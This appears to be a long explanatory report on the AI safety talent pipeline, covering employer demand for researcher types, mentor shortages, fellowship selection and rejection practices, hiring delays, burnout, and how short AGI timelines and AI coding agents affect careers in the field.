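Most employers wanted iterators. AI companies had a large backlog of experiments that experienced iterators could work through. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff needed amplifiers even more, to manage their growing teams. Few employers wanted connectors, partly because a small research group usually forms around one connector's idea. When asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good. A reader of the results compared asking employers about connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Existing organisations' hiring plans don't include people who might found new ones.

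The three types also take different amounts of time to train. MATS thought a capable engineer from another field might need six months or more of study to become a useful iterator. Amplifiers could learn most of their skills in ordinary management jobs. Connectors needed a long period of reading and arguing with people in the field, and MATS found it hard to tell in advance who would succeed. Its ten-week programme could provide only a little of this training, so it looked for applicants who already had about 90% of what they needed.

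In 2024, employers' needs and a short deadline favoured the same kind of training. A programme could take good programmers, give them a problem and a mentor, and have them contributing within months.

### Too few people to supervise juniors

MATS interviewed employers again in the last quarter of 2025, in 23 interviews that also covered policy and governance jobs. It found that talented juniors were arriving faster than organisations could take them on, because there were too few senior people to supervise them. Money alone didn't solve the problem, since each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before supervision gets worse.

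Employers responded by hiring people who needed very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who could set their own direction and contribute immediately. They had no time to recover from a bad hire, so they relied most on having worked with a candidate before, or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. Academic references counted for little because, as one complaint went, every professor calls their students brilliant. Some large organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

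Rapid growth would cause a shortage of supervisors even if everyone planned well. If the counts of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 were both complete, at most 36% of the 2025 workforce had been in the field for three years. The real share could be higher because the earlier count missed people, and some newcomers bring senior experience from elsewhere.

The number of trainees makes the shortage of managers look worse. MATS estimated in 2024 that one manager makes room for five to ten iterators. At that rate, the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish technical fellowships in 2026 would need 200 to 500 managers if they all found jobs. The whole field had only about 600 technical staff in September 2025, including juniors. The actual need is lower because many fellows will return to university or take another fellowship. But existing managers could meet it only if it were far lower.

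The shortage of supervision is a problem for Bergal's main proposal. Bergal thinks that many of the people who narrowly get jobs at large safety organisations could found or help start field-building organisations, and would have more impact there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that anyone able to do this should seriously consider it, but didn't know how many could. If the new organisations mainly attracted more beginners, those beginners would be seeking work from employers who already can't supervise the beginners they have. Bergal's list of suggested projects also includes programmes for mid-career professionals, which would help more because some of those recruits already know how to manage people.

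The evidence for a shortage of supervision is weaker than its prominence suggests. MATS Research chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and describes the results as a synthesis of impressions. It doesn't say how many of the 23 interviewees complained about supervision. MATS also provides the kind of mentoring that employers say they lack, and its report ends with a request for donations. The shortage is still plausible, and it fits Gleave's view that the field lacks research leads.

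### Three months or four weeks

Employers wanted to watch candidates for longer before hiring them, because a three-month fellowship project is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Yet some employers suggested four-week work trials, which would produce little research but let them screen four to five times as many people. Only about three such trials fit into three months, so these employers presumably also expected to spend less staff time on each candidate.

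Both requests make sense for an employer who can't spare anyone to teach. A four-week trial can show whether a candidate writes sound code and works well with the team. It shows much less about whether the candidate picks good problems, because testing a single idea can take six months. If trials replaced longer fellowships, employers would find iterators faster but know less about candidates' judgement. They would also miss candidates who can't take a month off for a job they may not get.

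MATS Research proposes that mentors rate every fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence in a standard evaluation, which the fellow could take to the next employer. That employer could then draw on the mentor's months of observation. The evaluation would take few resources and work on any timeline, but mentors would have to be candid about weak fellows, and people who write references often aren't candid.

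### AI agents and junior research work

By late 2025, employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Most technical organisations MATS interviewed thought connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. They also expected to need more amplifiers and more people who could direct AI systems well.

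This nearly reverses what employers had wanted eighteen months earlier. In 2024, interviewees' predictions had shown no consistent direction. When a reader asked how well the earlier report had held up, MATS replied that nobody had formally checked. The three types still seemed useful, but AI companies that wanted iterators now admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years.

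OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since measured how far agents have taken over such work inside one company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems but only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models.

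OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Learning to delegate the easier ones would have raised the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved.

However, these figures leave out tasks that agents finished with some help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the other 75% of attempts at writing code for running models as failures, but an attempt that needed one correction also falls into that 75%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

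A task with a clear goal that takes a few hours suits a junior researcher. An AI agent can now attempt it immediately, but someone has to notice when the result is wrong. Employers told MATS that senior engineers are much better at this, and that junior engineers often accepted poor code from AI and built on it until it needed rewriting. Companies may therefore still hire beginners, but expect them to have the judgement of someone more senior.

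AI agents can be expensive. The median OpenAI researcher's use of them in October came to $2,400 a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Two days of that is almost as much as MATS pays a fellow in a month. A nonprofit could find a fellow cheaper if it had someone to supervise the fellow.

*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, in which the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. A team could stop training beginners for that long and hardly notice, but if it stopped for five years, it might have nobody ready to replace the senior staff who left.

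OpenAI has nevertheless put more people onto safety work. Its measure of staff effort on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, transfers from other work, and the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The figure doesn't separate new hires from transfers, so it's unclear how many jobs went to outsiders. MATS found that AI companies rely heavily on their existing engineers to build safety measures into products. That work requires years of industry experience, and nobody can study it outside the companies.

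### The judgement that takes longest to build

Employers expect to depend more on research taste, but they have little time to teach it. MATS observed in 2024 that iterators with enough experience often do well in connectors' jobs, because running many experiments improves their judgement. If AI agents run the experiments, beginners may lose the paid work through which earlier researchers learned to choose good experiments.

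AI agents could also help beginners learn faster. If they cut the time it takes to test an idea from six months to one, someone working alone could test ten ideas in ten months rather than five years. But beginners who can't recognise misleading results would learn the wrong lessons from them, and they usually learn that skill from supervisors.

Some informal teaching may already be disappearing. The Next Web reports that the internal channels where OpenAI researchers asked colleagues for help had gone quiet, that fewer people came to teams' office hours, and that one team stopped holding them. Senior staff might use the time saved to mentor someone properly, but they might equally spend it on their own research, and they would hear fewer of the questions that show what a junior colleague has misunderstood.

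Good judgement may not stay scarce. OpenAI's researchers criticised their agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Taste may matter more over the next few years, as employers expect, but not necessarily after that.

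This makes timing difficult for the student. If she takes a ten-week fellowship next year, she would be looking for junior research work just as employers expect to need less of it. A five-year doctorate starting in autumn 2027 would end in 2032, after the whole period that employers were trying to predict. She could shorten the wait in a job or fellowship where she proposes some of the problems and an experienced researcher criticises them, but employers say they have too few such researchers.

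Policy work also depends on knowledge that takes time to acquire. Employers told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how policy gets made. Candidates can't learn much of this by reading. MATS suggests placing trainees in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, where they would also meet people who might hire them. Officials would still need time to teach them, but the trainees wouldn't have to compete with AI researchers for the same few mentors. MATS's suggestion rests on an even smaller sample, because it spoke to fewer governance employers.

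## Interviews with candidates and the cost of losing them

Employers told MATS they wanted people who could work with little supervision. Many people with ten or twenty years' experience want to join the field but can't find a way in, and fellowships reject thousands of younger applicants. Some of these people try again and succeed, and others give up. How much the field loses when they give up depends on who takes their place and how long their work would have mattered.

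### Getting into a fellowship

MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%, down from about 15% around 2024. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) shows where applicants were eliminated. A language model screened the first forms and removed about 10% of applicants. Language models then scored the remaining applications against set criteria, and about 60% of those applicants went no further. Mentors considered the last 804 and ranked 189, of whom 63 were put on a waiting list.

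Most programmes don't rely on AI to this extent. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, fellowship staff are usually sceptical of letting AI review CVs, except perhaps to remove obvious mismatches. But a few programmes get thousands of applications per round, so their reviewers have very little time for each one. Zurek thinks this may make selection worse, and that fellowships may lose many of their most promising candidates for quite random reasons.

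Many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, but the same people apply to several programmes, so their chance of getting into at least one is higher. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five fellowships would have a 14% chance of at least one offer. The chances aren't independent, since an application that is weak for one programme will be weak for the others too, but similar programmes look for different things. Zurek points out that a person who suits Astra may not suit MATS.

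MATS has also checked how well its applications predict fellows' performance. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (MATS, 2026) used data on 55 to 67 fellows from each of three earlier rounds and found that applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. MATS (2026) summarises this as about 25% at most. Two of the three figures are higher than that, but a statistical model fitted to so few people will explain some of the variation by chance, so all three are probably too high. MATS concluded that it could recognise weak applicants but that ranking people within the top fifth was largely guesswork.

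At MATS, scores on one coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. The test may still have been useful, because MATS had no ratings for the people it rejected. If the test had already removed everyone who couldn't code, scores would matter less among those who remained.

Some applicants get in after being rejected. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, and that mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The returning applicants may have improved, learned to write a better application, or been close to acceptance the first time. For those who eventually get in, rejection means a delay, usually of at least four months because MATS runs three fellowships a year. That is a sixth of the time available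 to someone who expects AGI in two years.

People who came close to acceptance often don't know it. For *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, the author collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and found that many send every applicant the same one. Almost all invited people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot's courses, which is frustrating advice for someone who has already taken them. Some programmes do better:

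- ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter, including one for people who are overqualified and might teach instead.
- MATS sent one applicant who reached the third stage long comments on their work test, much of it written by a language model.
- Horizon, which places people in policy jobs, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and pays their expenses.

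The author worries that generic rejection letters lead people to leave the field. That is plausible, but nobody has compared how many people reapply after different letters. Telling someone they were in the top 10%, as one of SPAR's letters does, takes almost no effort, so programmes don't need much evidence to justify it.

Zurek suggests going further and letting people who narrowly miss one fellowship go straight to an interview at another. This could help the fellowships that still have empty places after rejecting nearly everyone. Those programmes may have decided that the next applicant wasn't worth a mentor's time, and they may be right, because mentors are so scarce. But they may also have missed a good candidate among a thousand applications.

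### Experienced people looking for jobs

In 2026, two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety interviewed employers and other candidates about hiring for operations, management and similar jobs. They first contacted about 20 organisations and got seven interviews and one written reply. They then held 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who match candidates to jobs.

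Most of the 18 candidates came to the interviewers through publicity for the first round. People with a frustrating story to tell were probably more likely to respond. The interviewers also didn't separate candidates who had found work from those still looking. Their counts therefore show which problems exist, but not how common those problems are.

The candidates had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government, technology and communications. Thirteen described the move into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had attempted. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to try it while supporting families. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. The candidate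 would have expected less for a more senior job in another industry. Another candidate completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted.

Selecting candidates is difficult for employers too. One received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Reported reading times ranged from 30 seconds for a CV to about five minutes for a candidate, so reading them all would take between about six and 56 hours. Some applicants had used AI to match their CVs so closely to the advertisement that they couldn't discuss the experience listed. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Still, one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified for the next stage.

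Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the AI safety community: which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they used the right vocabulary. A newcomer could fail such questions despite caring a great deal about AI risk, and someone who knew the vocabulary could pass without caring much. Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals employers looked for. Several people had told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience that former government staff were too rigid for AI safety, though public health staff often have to make decisions with too little information.

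Knowledge of the field matters in some jobs. Employers in the first round disagreed about whether a good project manager could run a research team without knowing the field. But several thought that an experienced professional could learn enough for most non-research jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions, and that person became very useful within weeks.

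Rejected candidates rarely learn whether they lacked a skill, explained themselves badly or applied at the wrong time. Seven interviewees named feedback as one of the biggest things the field could improve. Candidates also hold back their own criticism, because an organisation that rejects them may later have to give them a reference.

Current vacancies are mostly for people with experience. On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. The count covers only organisations whose hiring systems publish a machine-readable list, and it misses jobs that employers fill privately. The interviews suggest, however, that many experienced professionals can't get past the selection process.

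### Working for free to get paid work

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes the same difficulty from a freelancer's side. Marais, a web designer, became worried about AI risk in late 2025 after watching a video about the *AI 2027* scenario. Over the next six months, Marais redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website as a volunteer, took courses, went to conferences and treated paid commercial work as a side project. Advisers kept saying the field needed these skills, but by June Marais had promising leads and no paid contract.

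One commenter's mentor was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income. The commenter wondered whether the system favours people who can afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Another thought people should stop saying that the field is desperate for generalists and say instead that it needs highly skilled generalists. If the field were desperate, they argued, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job.

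Ben West, who was trying to hire some, replied that this is hard to put in an advertisement. The word "senior" puts off talented young people, and asking for a "highly skilled generalist" mostly tests self-confidence. West could ask trusted contacts for recommendations, but would then never hire anyone outside that circle. Hiring through personal connections is quick and probably leads to fewer bad hires, but it does little to help the 670 people who answer an advertisement.

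Short fellowships don't suit many mid-career professionals either, because they would have to leave a secure job for three months with no guarantee of another. Some organisers have started looking for such people directly. In 2026, the organisers of a two-day workshop called Praxis used competition results to find champion debaters to invite, then helped interested participants apply for programmes. One sceptic warned against removing every obstacle, because obstacles filter out people who aren't committed, but admitted that family responsibilities can stop committed people too.

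### Slow hiring in a hurried field

Candidates said in interviews that some organisations openly preferred an empty post to the risk of hiring the wrong person, though one might expect people who think AGI is close to hire quickly. Seven candidates remarked on this caution, and some contrasted it with the field's willingness to take large risks in grantmaking.

Short timelines may even make employers more cautious. If a team has two years and loses six months to a bad manager, it has lost a quarter of its time. Employers gave MATS much the same reason for caution. But they can also lose that time by leaving the post empty, and they may notice this less because nobody has made a visible mistake. A commenter who had worked in financial and professional services said that those industries accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled posts.

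Some of the delay comes from inexperienced interviewers and poorly defined jobs rather than caution. Eight accounts mentioned interviewers who were still learning how to assess people in fields such as operations or communications. Five candidates had seen job descriptions that combined several unrelated tasks nobody else was doing, which makes it hard to recognise the right person. One candidate from the technology industry recommended making an offer to the first person who meets all the criteria. An employer would have to define those criteria first, and one recruiter had been asked to look for "taste" and "judgment" without a definition of either.

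The field's leaders may also feel less hurried than its recruitment material suggests. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and researchers before a meeting on existential risk, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Eight months is less than a tenth of the time until then, but a third of the time left for someone who expects AGI in two years. Several prominent forecasts have moved toward shorter timelines since the survey.

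### Leaving after getting in

A fellowship often leads to another temporary position. Roughly 75% of MATS fellows now continue into an extension of six to twelve months. Among 647 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one. University postdocs also move between temporary contracts, but theirs usually last years, while an AI safety fellow may have to apply for the next position after a few months.

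Nobody has published a count of how many people in AI safety have permanent jobs. The estimate of 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 doesn't separate permanent staff from people on short contracts, and the 80% of MATS alumni who stay in the field could include many who move from one grant to the next. People with savings can manage insecure work for longer than people with children or debts, so it probably affects who stays as well as how many.

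Spencer Greenberg surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes, and between 60 and 110 people answered each question. He told 80,000 Hours that 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 59% reported burnout (*Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*). Just over half said that psychological problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

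These figures are high, but the respondents chose to take part, and people who were struggling may have been more interested in the subject. Many of the respondents didn't work on AI. The results also aren't clearly worse than those in other competitive research jobs. In an international Nature survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving because of concerns about work-related mental health. Short contracts and long hours, rather than beliefs about AGI, could explain much of the strain in both groups.

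Belief in an approaching catastrophe could still make it harder to stop working. One senior programme manager thought that burnout in AI safety can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because they find it hard to justify a break. A participant in the Generator Residency, a 2026 summer programme for generalists in Berkeley, knew someone there who had been fairly sure they would make a major life change to work on AI safety. That person soon burned out, went back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the AI safety work they were already doing. Workload alone didn't seem to explain the burnout. People in Berkeley could talk about AI at work, over lunch and again with their housemates.

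The same participant has been running a SPAR project this autumn on how AI safety work affects relationships with partners, family and old friends. The plan was to interview some of those people, since they may notice changes that colleagues don't. For now the evidence is mostly anecdotal, though 32% of Greenberg's respondents reported loneliness or isolation and 28% reported difficulties with other people.

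None of this shows how many people leave AI safety each year, or whether those who expect AGI soonest are more likely to leave. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* suggests that its data could show how many alumni remain in the field after one, two and three years, and calls the analysis fairly straightforward. Someone would also have to contact those who left to find out why.

### The time spent on applications

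The two interviewers estimated how much time candidates spend on one vacancy. If 500 people each spend four hours on an application, the total is 2,000 hours, and only four of those hours lead to a job. Even if 90% of the applications are AI-written and take almost no effort, the other 50 people spend 200 hours between them, or five working weeks. The estimate leaves out later stages such as interviews and work trials.

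Four hours may be too low an estimate for the most competitive fellowships. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant who didn't get an offer from MATS recorded spending 22 hours on the application: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. If everyone who applied for the summer 2026 fellowship spent four hours on the form, the 804 people who reached the mentors spent another 13, and the 519 whom mentors invited to a test or interview spent three more, the total would be about 21,000 hours. That is 165 hours for each offer, compared with about 400 hours of work in a ten-week fellowship.

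That total is a rough estimate because it applies one applicant's hours from a different round to everyone. Some of the time is also useful to applicants. The same applicant recommended putting effort into the MATS form because other fellowships ask similar questions, and people may learn something from drafting a research proposal. Some applicants would have spent the time on another application anyway. But people with full-time jobs and children have less spare time, so a 22-hour process probably loses some of the experienced candidates employers say they want.

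### What an empty post or a lost candidate costs

If an employer rejects a good candidate and hires someone nearly as good, the field loses only the small difference between them. It loses much more if nobody fills the post, or if the rejected person would have been far better than the one hired. The table compares these cases using invented numbers. It gives losses in months of the best candidate's work and assumes the work stops mattering after either two years or ten.

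| What happens | Loss if two years remain | Loss if ten years remain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone 95% as productive starts today | 1.2 months (5%) | 6 months (5%) |
| The post stays empty for eight months, then the best candidate starts | 8 months (33%) | 8 months (7%) |
| Someone a third as productive starts today | 16 months (67%) | 80 months (67%) |

An employer who could hire someone acceptable today but waits eight months for a better candidate loses a third of the available time if two years remain, and a fifteenth if ten years remain. To make up for the delay, the better candidate must be 50% more productive in the first case and 7% more productive in the second.

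The empty post also wastes more time than the applications do, at least in the interviewers' cautious example. An eight-month vacancy loses about 35 working weeks, while the 50 applicants who made a real effort spent five weeks in total. If all 500 had made a real effort, they would have spent 50 weeks, more than the vacancy lost.

It is unclear how much better the first-choice candidate usually is than the second. In a survey connected with a 2024 meeting, leaders of effective altruism organisations put the median difference in value between the two at $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* warns that participants had only 30 minutes for the survey and that some may have misunderstood the questions. One commenter thought the answers implied a gap of about a third of the job's total value, and that this was much too high,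 especially for junior posts.

MATS's results suggest that selectors often can't tell which of the top applicants will do best. If so, the field may lose some exceptional people, and reading the same application forms more carefully won't identify many of them. A programme would do better to admit more people and see how they work, provided it could find mentors for them.

Fear of a bad hire can still justify some delay. But suppose an employer can hire someone in two months with a 20% chance of making a bad choice, or in eight months with no risk. A good hire does one month of work each month. A bad one undoes one month of other people's work each month, leaves after six months, and takes two more months to replace with someone good. With two years remaining, the slow process yields 16 months of useful work. The fast one yields 22 months if the first choice is good and eight if it isn't,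 for an average of 19.2.

In this example, hiring quickly is better unless the chance of a bad hire exceeds 43%. If the chance is 20%, the slow process is equally good only if a bad hire undoes 22 months of good work, instead of six. An events manager is unlikely to do that much damage, but someone who handles confidential model weights or represents the organisation to a government could. Employers therefore have good reason to take longer over those appointments than over the rest.

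The calculation changes when a person leaves the field altogether. Suppose a newcomer would have needed six months to become useful. When she leaves, the field loses a year and a half of work if AGI arrives in two years, and nine and a half years if it arrives in ten. If both dates are equally likely, the average loss is five and a half years, and 86% of that comes from the ten-year case. An organisation that plans only for the short timeline will therefore put too little effort into feedback and tolerable working conditions, because most of the benefit of keeping people comes later.

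Burnout among people already employed might do more harm than slow hiring or clumsy rejections. One forum writer used an AI model to estimate how much of its total output the AI safety workforce loses to mental health problems. The estimate was 6–7%, with a likely range of 3–13%. That would equal about 70 of the 1,100 full-time equivalents counted in 2025. But the writer had only skimmed the model's working, and nobody has measured the loss directly.

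### People who are better off where they are

The field loses nothing when someone makes a good decision not to join. Seven of the 18 professionals interviewed had come to feel they couldn't keep trying, and the leaders of programmes that help people into AI safety had advised some candidates to consider other directions. Some of that advice was probably right. A civil servant who understands AI risk may have more influence inside a ministry than as one of 670 applicants for a job at a nonprofit. If she would do 80% as much good in her present job as in AI safety, persuading her to move would gain only the other 20%, and she would bear the burden of moving.

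Others stopped applying but stayed involved. Five of the professionals had started their own projects and three were considering it. One interviewee worried that this would produce many disconnected efforts when existing projects needed help to grow, but also thought that trying many things at once might be the best strategy when nobody knows what will work. A communications specialist with more than 20 years' experience, who commented on Marais, was willing to accept that there might be no shortage, and was happy for the people getting the jobs if they were the most capable.

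Candidates who would do better to stay in their current jobs need to hear that early. Someone told after one interview has lost an afternoon, but after eight months of tests they may already have left the job they should have kept.

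## First-hand accounts of haste and of slower preparation

In 2026, a group of newcomers to AI safety argued on LessWrong that many people in the field, themselves included, don't really understand what they are working on. They had seen people rush into fellowships and research before learning the main arguments about AI risk, and then choose projects because they sounded roughly helpful. For example, someone runs a conference because they think it is probably good, without asking whether something else would do more.

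The newcomers liked speed, but thought that people who move too fast never work out a theory of change, an account of how their work would reduce risk. Many copy respected people instead. Aspiring technical researchers hope to join Redwood Research or Anthropic because those places are popular, although people in the field disagree about whether they would do the most good there, or should do technical research at all. Some pick problems they can make progress on, which may matter much less than they appear to. Others go into training and support work, which is often easier to enter and seems likely to multiply someone else's impact.

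One reader doubted that support work was crowding out other work, guessing that far more people work directly on problems such as alignment. In the September 2025 count, more than half of the staff were in technical roles, which supports that guess. Another reader noted that the newcomers hadn't named any project that failed because nobody had thought it through.

The newcomers blamed a culture of getting things done and didn't mention AGI forecasts, but a commenter did. The commenter wanted people to slow down but wondered whether they could when everyone expects fast results from AI tools and there is a "(major) panic" that AGI is a few years away.

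### Acting as if in an emergency

Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) proposed two tests for how far to disrupt ordinary life. One is how long the emergency will last. Skipping sleep makes sense for someone with five hours to finish a task, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping. The other is how well people know what would help. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can sensibly take a mind-numbing job with long hours, because they know the money will let them keep the home. Someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem should usually protect their general abilities, since they can't tell which ones they will need.

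If AGI were certain to arrive in two years, the first test might justify something close to a sprint. But Salamon relied mainly on the second. She thought nobody had a good idea of how to make AI safe, so even over five years, people wearing themselves out on one approach might contribute at least as much by building skills, friendships and serious interests instead. A newcomer whose forecast shortens from ten years to five therefore has little reason to reject her advice. The advice applies less where people know what to do. A security engineer who finds a flaw in the system protecting a company's models should fix it this week, and Salamon favoured doing the obvious experiments.

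When a reader asked how many people she knew who had lost the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of AI safety or effective altruism, she easily recalled five who had told her so unprompted and suspected it of about 20 more. She thought two of the five had a better chance than most of reducing the risk. These cases show that the problem exists, but she didn't say how many people she knew who had kept their hobbies.

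Around 2016, Salamon herself put off having a child, partly because she thought AI might come soon and she could help make it safe. The decision seemed sound to her and her friends for a few years, but she later linked it to a kind of depression in which she found it hard to care about anything.

Some of the appeal of an emergency is unrelated to the evidence for it. Ben Pace, reviewing the essay a year later, had noticed that he was drawn to situations that left him only one option, because he didn't have to weigh alternatives. Salamon suspected that urgent messages also spread well, since people are urged to pass them on before thinking them over. She pointed out that this doesn't make any particular warning false.

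Rob Bensinger liked the essay but worried that it pushed readers too far in one direction. He thought many people need to hear that they ask too little of themselves and could do good work on AI risk without giving up a full life. Salamon's essay distinguishes the two kinds of urgency by how people live. If someone who has become worried about AI is sleeping, exercising, making friends and trying new things, the worry has probably woken them up. If they live on stimulants and have no time to read a textbook, they are using up abilities they will need later.

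The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, sees a similar problem among volunteers. Protests take a lot of cooperation and start small, so some people lose patience and hope for a video that changes minds within days. They move from one short-lived plan to another and think anyone who supports a three-to-six-year strategy isn't taking the danger seriously. Some seem to repeat "three years" like a mantra because they expect to be able to stop then.

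Jurkovic also wants a slowdown, but asks for much quicker results. The PauseAI leader thinks people should plan around the times when they can intervene, not the date when it will be too late. An election or a pending bill might set an earlier deadline than AGI does. When a reader asked whether nobody should work on the shortest timelines, the PauseAI leader questioned whether people were really working on them or just panicking.

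The campaigner's forecast shows how fear can affect judgement. In 2023, the campaigner estimated a 20–40% chance of the worst outcomes, such as extinction or the collapse of society. The estimate later rose to about 60%, which the campaigner attributes partly to events but mainly to feeling scared and powerless every day. If other people's forecasts shift in the same way, panic caused by short timelines could lead people to shorten their timelines further. However, the campaigner has an obvious reason to prefer patience, because a campaign needs volunteers who stay for years.

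### Status, money and difficulty

Short timelines can also discourage people from writing up their work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

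Speed is only part of the explanation, though. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Only the last reason has much to do with haste. Skipping the academic literature can also waste time. Researchers in language processing told Transformer that eager interpretability trainees tend to reinvent existing methods.

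John Wentworth, a researcher who trained fellows at MATS, thinks researchers drift towards easy problems in large part because they get stuck on hard ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, from late 2024, he compares most alignment researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. People who attempt the hardest problems have no results to show and often move on, while those who choose easier problems get results, so they stay and attract others. If he is right, the field would neglect hard problems whether AGI timelines were short or long.

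Wentworth expected most of the field to disagree and didn't try to persuade them in that post, because answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. Short programmes would strengthen the effect he describes, because a fellow who spends five weeks of a ten-week placement stuck on a hard problem has only half the time left to produce something for the next application. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme at MATS, more than 60% of fellows listed their publication record as an obstacle to a research career. That share had fallen during the programme, and MATS suggested that fellows were choosing publishable projects more deliberately instead of changing direction repeatedly. Wentworth recommends counting changes of direction as a rough measure of progress, so he would see the same behaviour as a bad sign.

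Funding can discourage reflection too. The co-founder of Lens Academy, which teaches online courses on AI risk, suspects that people don't think hard about what is worth doing because they expect funders to decide for them. This would matter most for work that needs computing power, collaborators or a full-time salary. Status has a similar effect, because "I thought hard for 100h" doesn't improve a CV the way a fellowship does. If this is right, longer timelines alone wouldn't make newcomers more thoughtful, and someone would also have to pay them for thinking or at least give them credit for it.

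AI agents may also draw researchers towards easy problems. A writer on LessWrong worries that researchers will increasingly do whatever their agents do well, since anyone who works on something else will look slow. Because everyone uses much the same few agents, they would all move towards the same kinds of work. Nobody has tested this, but OpenAI's agents are much better at some research tasks than at others, so the incentive exists.

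*Stop Applying And Get To Work* is by someone who began moving into AI safety in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. The writer decided that applications rewarded looking competent more than being competent, and that with little time left before AGI, it made no sense to keep getting better at them. They stopped pursuing credentials and status to do some work, though the head of a fellowship might see this as impatience.

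### People who learned by doing

Reflection can also go badly. A researcher who replied to the newcomers on LessWrong had spent a lot of time on high-level strategy while entering the field, and said it "mainly left me stressed, confused, and demotivated". The researcher found it hard to get excited about a project while constantly wondering whether it would turn out to be useless, or even harmful. The researcher had learned something and may have become better at research, but thought people could easily overdo it.

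The commenter who had asked whether slowing down was possible also defended people who join fellowships early. These people may be trying to learn enough about the field to make better decisions, and they can't always do that by reading alone. Neel Nanda's year of internships fits this view, since he learned from it that he could do the work, which he would not have learned from a month of strategic reading.

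A third commenter trusted other people's thinking more than their own. After reading work by Holden Karnofsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, this commenter saw no reason to expect to do better, and preferred to spend the time on a job, friends and hobbies. The co-founder of Lens objected that people who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the reasons behind it, so they can't tell when to change it. Someone who chose interpretability because a respected researcher recommended it might not notice when that researcher's argument stops applying.

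The stressed researcher also thought the field should have room for people who don't want to be strategists. An engineer may see that building superintelligence is a bad idea and want to help without studying every theoretical argument. Such people would have to let others choose their work, and the researcher worried that somebody could then steer them towards bad aims. Lens replied that not everyone needs to be a strategist, but more people should be better at strategy, because a few people probably have most of the impact and many of them are probably good strategists.

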